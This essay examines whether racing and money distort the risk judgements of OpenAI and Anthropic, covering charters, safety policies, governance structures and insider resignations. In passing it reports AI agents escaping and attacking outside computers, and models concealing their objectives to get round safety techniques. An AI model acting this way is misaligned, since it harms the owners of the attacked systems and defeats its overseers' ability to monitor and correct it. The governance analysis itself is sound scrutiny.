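To test whether racing distorts beliefs, an experiment would have to leave participants unsure of the danger. For example, experimenters could use a true risk of 40% to generate a mix of reassuring and alarming test results for an imaginary AI model, and give every participant the same results. Participants would estimate the risk, with a bonus for accuracy, and then choose between Safe and Unsafe development.

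The experimenters would divide participants at random into three groups. The first would develop the model with no rival. The second would also estimate the risk without knowing of any rival, but would then learn that it is in a race. The third would know about the race before opening the file. In both races, both players would lose all their earnings if there were a setback, whoever caused it.

| Invented results | Average estimate of the risk | Share choosing Unsafe |
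| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | 40% | 40% |
| Learns of the race after estimating | 40% | 60% |
| Knows of the race from the start | 30% | 70% |

With results like these, incentives would explain the first 20-point rise in Unsafe choices, since the second group's risk estimates match those of people with no rival. Changed beliefs would probably explain the other 10 points. To check this, the experimenters could tell half of the third group the true risk just before they choose. If beliefs were responsible, Unsafe choices in that half should fall back to about 60%. The second group should also estimate the risk again before choosing, in case its members lower their estimates once they hear about the race.

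The same design could test the effects of investment and of rivals. A fourth group would race with backing from another participant, who takes a share of any prize and can withdraw support from a slow player. Everyone could also earn a bonus for predicting their rival's choice, which would show whether racers expect rivals to be more reckless than they are. If backers chose whom to fund after seeing the first estimates, the experimenters could measure how strongly investors favour optimistic players before anyone has a stake.

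Such an experiment would need more people than Fernández Domingos and Han had. If each person made one choice, it would take about 350 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a 10-point difference between them.

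## What companies did when caution would have cost them

Nobody has run that experiment on a frontier developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic both made written promises of caution when they were much smaller, and later had to choose between keeping those promises and keeping up with rivals. The promises show what each company's leaders thought sensible before billions of dollars were at stake, so they are a benchmark for the leaders' later judgement, though a rough one, because leaders may also have good reasons to change their minds.

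### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its April 2018 charter, it worried that developers might race to finish AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

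In the two-company game used earlier, a company that keeps such a promise cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, but its own payoff falls from −37.5 to −60 unless the winner shares the prize. That is a reasonable trade for a nonprofit that counts everyone's losses, and OpenAI had no shareholders in 2018. A year later, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

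OpenAI has never stopped competing with anyone under this clause. Anthropic is the most obvious company it could apply to, since it presents itself as a safety company and has often led the model rankings. OpenAI's leaders could answer, perhaps correctly, that Anthropic is not careful enough to qualify, or that its chance of reaching AGI within two years is below half. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met, and deciding that they are would mean giving up its main business. Its inaction therefore fits all three views. There may be no rival that qualifies, OpenAI's leaders may prefer not to notice one that does, or they may have noticed one and not want to lose.

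### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled OpenAI. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, and the company had told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale, and the employees' payout, in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to go. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

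The evidence is mixed on whether this was a victory of money over safety, as people often describe it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety also has a safety problem.

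The staff's revolt does not show that money had changed their beliefs either. Employees who cared only about the share sale would have threatened to leave, but so would employees who sincerely thought the board had blundered, especially as the directors explained so little. The episode is better evidence about who had power over the company. Investors had no legal right to overrule the board, but most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and another company was ready to hire them.

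According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei that weekend whether he would replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This was probably the closest OpenAI has come to doing what its charter describes, and it happened only while the board and management were in open conflict.

### The end of the cap on returns

OpenAI's need for capital then began to reshape the company. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors gained the right to ask for their money back if it did not become a more conventional business within two years. In early 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to lead a much larger round, but could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

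In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company, explaining that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on investors' returns, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares.

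The cap had weakened one incentive to race. An early investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, so that investor would gain no more if AGI returned ten thousand times the original stake than if it returned a hundred times. By removing the cap, the restructuring increased what investors stood to gain from reaching AGI first in the scenarios where it pays off most and may also be most dangerous.

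OpenAI's stated reason closely matches the incentive explanation. It needed money, investors set terms, and it met most of them. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have believed that AI had become safer. The attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control, though that may not be permanent. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, it would be no surprise for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

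### A rule for careless rivals

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Under this policy, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" for risk after it had added safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

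OpenAI attached conditions to this adjustment. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI was under clear pressure to move quickly. The Financial Times reported in the same month that the company was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models.

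There is a sound argument for the exception. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards would block 90 of them. If every comparable model has similar safeguards, those 90 get no help. If a rival then offers an equally capable model without safeguards, perhaps 80 of them use that instead. OpenAI's safeguards now stop only 10 people, but still inconvenience as many honest biologists as before. A company that judged its situation perfectly might therefore relax its safeguards.

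The argument is much weaker for a loss of control. If OpenAI's AI agents escape and attack other people's computers, they add to whatever damage a rival's agents are doing, so OpenAI's precautions against an escape are just as useful when a competitor is careless.

The rule also depends on OpenAI's opinion of its rivals. If companies judge one another accurately, the condition about staying more protective prevents a downward spiral, because two companies cannot both be more protective than each other. The condition fails if each company underrates the other. Suppose Larch and its rival both have safeguards that deserve 80 out of 100, but each rates the other's 10 points too low. Larch rates its rival's at 70 and relaxes its own to 75, believing they are still more protective. The rival then rates Larch's at 65 and relaxes its own to 70. Larch now rates the rival's at 60 and relaxes its own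 to 65. Both companies sincerely believe they have kept their promise.

Anthropic had already written a similar exception into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, with a promise to press the American government for regulation if it ever used it. Two companies with different reputations adopted similar clauses within six months, which suggests a shared incentive more than a peculiarity of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI must announce any adjustment it makes under its exception, so outsiders could then check whether the rival's safeguards were as weak as OpenAI thought.

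### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. It still provides for delay, but in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, at a valuation of $380 billion. Its stated reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models.

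This argument is almost exactly the incentive explanation, with a claim about the public good added. Its weakness is that Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals and could foresee that some of them would not pause. A critic may therefore suspect that what had changed was how much money a pause would cost. In 2023 a pause would have halted a start-up with little revenue, whereas by early 2026 it would have halted a business selling at a rate of about $14 billion a year.

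Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company learned something in those years. In 2023 it could hope that other developers would make equally firm promises and that governments would then turn them into law. Rivals wrote frameworks, but neither those frameworks nor the law required all developers to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that tests for dangerous capabilities also turned out to be harder to interpret than Anthropic had expected. A leader with no shares in the company might well have revised the policy on this evidence, but it is much less clear whether that leader would have removed the pause or kept it and moved the thresholds.

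In October, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including the new policy. He also objected that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker document for legal compliance, which contains no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows what the next test will show, but it also lets Anthropic's leaders decide at the time instead of following a threshold the company wrote in advance. That leaves fewer constraints on their judgement if it is biased.

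In February 2026, the month of the policy change, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also declared Anthropic a national security risk, as Nolan recounts. Within weeks, Anthropic's leaders gave up a promise that could have lost them their place in the race and kept a restriction that lost them customers, so simple greed does not explain both decisions.

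### A call to slow down before a sale of shares

Amodei published his September essay on pacing three days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the resignation as the start of a surge in public attention. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

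Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

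Anthropic therefore made a unilateral commitment only to the step that does not directly limit its speed. Amodei wrote openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also said that pacing did not mean halting model training, and Anthropic released its next leading model eight weeks later.

This is how a clear-headed player in a race should behave, and it fits the two-company game well. But legislation and treaties usually take years, and Amodei's own warning concerned the following 6 to 12 months. Someone who fully believed both would want a fallback in case nobody else agreed in time. In Gan's model, one developer that slowed alone still reduced the danger noticeably. Amodei may think the real effect is far smaller, and he could be right, but his case for waiting depends heavily on that estimate.

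Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic published its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Amodei had written in September that the industry must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will provide the evaluators but will not do the rest of the pacing on its own.

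Anthropic also warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models follow their designers' intentions "may decline". This is because the models write a large and growing share of its code, do more and more of its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It wrote this while raising money for more capable models, so it has plainly not persuaded itself that the danger is imaginary.

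But a prospectus is poor evidence of what a company believes. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so its lawyers list every hazard they can think of and discourage boasts that might turn out false. Mowshowitz finds the discussion of extinction brief, and thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Amodei told the public that self-improving AI might escape control, while Anthropic told investors that it needed such AI to compete. If the emphasis shifts with the audience, that looks more like salesmanship than distorted belief, because people who have deceived themselves should tell everyone much the same story. Both statements may also simply be true, since the most dangerous technology in a race can also be the one a company needs to keep up with its rivals.

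### From an essay to a law

One test of bad incentives, discussed earlier, is whether a company that asks for rules also supports enforceable ones. Anthropic's record that autumn was mixed. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, left out pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's dealings with the federal government, said some ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is in practice announcing what it would accept.

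By November, Amodei had added pacing of the frontier as a whole to the laws he proposed. His second essay also called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. This answers much of the criticism of the October draft, which would have overridden much state law. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

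The incentive explanation predicts these requests. The requested rules would bind rivals as well as Anthropic, and a speed limit would affect what Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's core business plan. Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, however, and better evidence will come from which clauses Anthropic's lobbyists defend when a bill reaches Congress.

The November essay also shows where someone who talks so openly about catastrophe could still be biased. Amodei writes that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

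Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster would not show a bias about how much his company's own care achieves. Suppose someone thinks that the right choices would reduce the risk to 1%, the wrong ones would leave it at 40%, and the right ones have a 60% chance of prevailing. The overall risk is then about 17%, within Amodei's range. Another person could reach 17% while thinking that careful companies make almost no difference. Although their estimates match, the first person has a reason to build and the second has a reason to stop.

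Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on what the company believes, whereas under the 2023 policy a missed safeguard would have triggered a pause whatever the leaders believed about AI in general.

### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe company

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

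The signatories are a strange coalition. They include safety researchers, ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal winners signed. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The statement mostly alleges hypocrisy, since a company that uses "safety branding" to court investors knows what it is doing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, instead alleged distorted belief when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The two charges are hard to combine, because leaders who have convinced themselves are not merely pretending, but each could be true of different people in the same company.

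Some of the charges against Anthropic are better supported than others. The prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic wants to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. The complaint that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, since the company published the new policy and Karnofsky defended it at length. The leaked bill supports the critics on lobbying, but Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, than the one that passed.

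Some signatories have conflicts of interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI, though for a token salary and no shares. Most of the academics on the list have no such connection, and many have not worked on frontier models, so their signatures are better evidence of how Anthropic looks from outside than of what its leaders think.

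Amodei had answered many of the same charges a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. He agreed that Anthropic had handled some matters badly, including a letter telling Congress that Claude's attacks on outside computers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. He regarded deals for computing power and the use of Claude to speed up research as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He then listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety in the past year, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that many of these steps were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act.

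### Who could overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's founders anticipated that money might affect their decisions, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard against it. The trust has five seats for trustees whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as "financially disinterested". They hold a single special share that lets them elect four of the company's seven directors but pays them nothing, so they do not profit if Anthropic grows.

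The founders hold a different special share through their own company, and this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic cannot dilute this power by issuing more stock. If the seven founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

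Outside shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to make Anthropic race. Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. This weakens one version of the incentive explanation, because Anthropic's leaders cannot blame shareholders' instructions if the company moves too fast. But they still face competitors and have to pay for computing power and attract new capital.

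The trustees have less power than their four board seats suggest. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that they choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy. The pseudonymous writer loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so just before the share sale Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees could have changed that by filling the seat.

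Others can also overrule the trust. In 2023, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, lawyers who helped design it wrote that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details, so nobody outside could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no stockholder override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

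That gives the final say to people with a large financial stake. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, before the promised gifts. The trust can still make a reckless decision slower and more embarrassing, but it cannot guarantee that someone without a financial interest makes the final decision.

### Whether people without shares decided differently

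If money distorts judgement, people with the same information but no stake should sometimes reach different conclusions. A few cases from OpenAI and Anthropic bear on this, but the evidence is mixed.

The independent directors who dismissed Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, and they accepted a risk to its value that almost nobody on the staff would accept. But they were judging a chief executive's honesty, so the case is weak evidence about the danger of AI. The attorneys general, who also had no shares, changed OpenAI's plan in 2025. They had a legal duty to protect a charity's assets and would have objected even if every executive's beliefs had been accurate.

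Share ownership alone doesn't easily explain Altman's behaviour. He was already leading the race in 2023, when he told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Status, power and attachment to a project can also motivate people. He may also have been right about racing, or have been the kind of optimist a company like OpenAI selects.

Anthropic's trustees should be the best comparison, because they see more than outsiders and gain nothing from growth. They have not publicly opposed the February policy or the sale of shares, which is modest evidence that people with no financial stake can find Anthropic's reasoning persuasive. The evidence would be stronger if the trustees were more independent in other ways. They depend on the company for much of their information, and existing trustees choose new ones, so they may share the company's outlook from the start.

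The trustees' expertise also matters, because trustees without a background in AI alignment may be free of financial bias and still have to take the company's word on the hardest technical questions. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 for a government post.

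### What caution has cost

Developers have sometimes accepted a loss for the sake of caution or principle. The table lists Anthropic's clearest cases. The value of the gift to its Public Benefit Fund is the 846.8 million shares Lichtenberg reports multiplied by the $83 offering price.

| Decision | Cost | Effect on the speed of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back the first Claude, 2022 | Not known | Delayed its release by months |
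| Refusing Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars of revenue, according to Amodei | None directly |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | None directly |
| Restricting Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not known | Delayed wide release, but not research |
| Giving about 5% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund, 2026 | About $70 billion of stock | None directly |

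Some of these sacrifices are large, but the decisions whose cost can be estimated did not slow the development of AI. Anthropic has been more willing to give up money than its position at the frontier.

A company that cared only about profit would not behave like this. The pattern is consistent with three explanations. Leaders may believe, in line with the race-to-the-top argument, that staying at the frontier is essential to their mission. They may be responding to incentives, since a company can survive losing some customers more easily than losing its lead. They may also be biased, in that people who would never compromise their principles for money have come to overestimate how much the world needs them to be in the lead.

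Anthropic also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. It probably lost some sales as a result. But the decision also left more computing power for its main models, so an ambitious competitor with no interest in safety might have done the same.

Mythos Preview is a stronger example. Anthropic judged the model so capable at cyberattacks that it first offered it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This meant turning away customers for what may have been the best model in the world. The loss is hard to estimate because Anthropic was short of computing power that year and might have struggled to serve such a large model to everyone. The limited release also brought Anthropic useful publicity. To estimate the loss, an outsider would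 need to know how much access to Mythos Anthropic could have supplied, at what price, and how many of the customers it turned away bought another Claude model instead.

Google became less cautious about releasing chatbots after a rival released one. Before 2022, it had built chatbots but declined to release them widely, partly because they gave false and offensive answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to announce a competitor within about ten weeks. Its engineers had still not fixed the false answers. Google's incentives had changed, but it had also learned that the public would tolerate a chatbot that was often wrong.

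Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, reportedly in part because its leaders feared that a competitor would beat them, and gained an enormous lead among consumers. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anyone at Anthropic who remembers this has an honest reason to doubt that one company's restraint achieves much. But it is a single case, and a poor test of whether rivals would also hold back, because Anthropic had kept quiet about the model it was withholding and OpenAI had no public restraint to respond to.

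## What insiders say, and what it cost them to say it

The companies' decisions fit several explanations, so it helps to know what reasons insiders give. Much of what they say is meant for customers, investors and regulators, and both reassurance and alarm can serve the speaker's interests. Private diaries are more reliable evidence because they aren't written for those audiences. Statements that people gave up a fortune to make are also more reliable, because few would do that for something they didn't believe.

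Suppose 10 in 100 researchers who think their company is endangering everyone would resign and forfeit their shares to say so, and 1 in 100 researchers who don't think so would do the same. An outsider who was 50% confident that a particular researcher was sincere should be about 91% confident after the resignation. Signing a petition takes much less sacrifice. If 60 in 100 of the worried researchers and 30 in 100 of the others would sign one, a signature should raise the outsider's confidence only to 67%. Neither figure is the probability that the company is dangerous, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

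### Private papers that came out in court

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent an email about OpenAI to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. It became public in 2024 through the American government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had wrongly dismissed the work of OpenAI and Google's AI labs when they seemed to be competing over game-playing stunts. He then found that Microsoft needed about six months to reproduce a language model Google had already built, because Microsoft's computing systems were inadequate. He was "very, very worried", and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the company's finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest. Within six weeks Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

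The email is strong evidence that fear of a rival led to a large investment, but weak evidence of bias. Google really was ahead, and the competition led Scott to correct a mistaken opinion. He was also writing to people who could approve a bigger budget. The published part of the email is about computing and products, not catastrophe.

OpenAI's founders feared Google from the beginning. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, and the dispute made many of the founders' messages public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was proposing a nonprofit project, so this argument for racing is older than the fortunes that now depend on it. But Musk was a potential backer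 who already feared Google's lab DeepMind, so Altman had reason to choose an argument Musk would like.

By 2017 the founders suspected one another as well. While Musk was negotiating for control of a proposed for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship, so they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI published that message to show that Musk had understood its need for capital. Musk argues that the founders misled him about whether OpenAI would remain a charity.

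Of the insiders' accounts, Brockman's diary comes closest to one written only for himself, though parts of it became public in January 2026. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had picked out lines from a tense negotiation in which Musk himself wanted a for-profit company and demanded control of it.

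The first entry shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that this changed his view of AI's dangers, which neither entry mentions. The second entry is some evidence against self-deception, because in it he noticed that a convenient statement might be false. But lawyers for both sides chose what to make public, and Musk's had a strong incentive to choose the most embarrassing pages.

### Resignations with shares at stake

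When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, departing employees who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million, which by his account was around 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

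He still had his fears while he held shares, but he had worked on AI risk for years before joining, so any bias would have had to overcome a settled opinion. He stayed in contact with people in the industry after he left. Mills reports that he has since been invited to speak to current employees about his safety research.

What Jacob Coxon gave up is harder to establish. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *曾经拼命加速的AI巨头，终于开始怕AI了* (2026), he would have received a huge share award had he stayed two more months.

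Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) supports the timing of Coxon's departure but gives no value for the stock he gave up. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before any stock vests. Companies usually release shares in instalments, so if Coxon had, for example, a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have secured only $500,000 of it.

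Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from a scandal at a competitor. But he said neither company was acting responsibly, and a general slowdown would probably reduce the value of both. He also gained attention, which is a kind of reward. Huxiu reports that he asked friends to help spread his post and set up a group of about ten people to share it, though anyone with a serious warning might do the same.

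His most credible remarks may be those that weaken his own case. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in the future.

When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned earlier in the year, he said that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. People can set something aside only if they still know that it matters, so his complaint is closer to the incentive explanation than to distorted belief. Sharma had joined in 2023 and had presumably earned some shares by the time he left, so leaving cost him a smaller proportion of what he could have kept than it cost Coxon.

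### What people say while keeping their jobs

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down.

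Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, since Amodei and several other co-founders signed too. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Even so, a July 28 copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These numbers don't show where concern is most common, because the companies differ greatly in size and in how safe it feels to sign.

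The statement is also comfortable for its signatories, since people paid well to build dangerous technology may like to hear that competition leaves their employer no choice. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes the problem accurately but also spreads the responsibility widely.

Other witnesses with less to gain from blaming competition agree with the signatories about the pressure. Scott described it in private, and Coxon and Sharma as they left. Outside experts also take it seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 types of AI risk. They gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The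 testimony is strong evidence that developers feel pressure to move fast, but much weaker evidence of how far investors cause that pressure, because the witnesses talk more about rivals than about shareholders.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

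Anonymity makes it safer to criticise an employer, but it stops readers from checking what a source owns, knows or wants. Some sources were also outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its reply that staff are worried. The fear that executives will choose profits could come true even if every executive judges the danger correctly.

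### Whether insiders give lower numbers

Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is high, though people inside the companies should give lower estimates than people outside if money simply made them deny the danger.

The main survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used that survey to represent expert opinion in November 2026. The sample included researchers who worked for companies as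 well as academics.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that includes leading scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at frontier companies. The newest figures are from May and June 2026, when panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

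| Who gave the estimate | Event | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | Median 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | Median 5% |

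Hubinger's figure is at least twice the panel's highest median for 2050, even though it covers a much worse event and a shorter period. It would be less unusual among the researchers of 2023, whose mean is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers.

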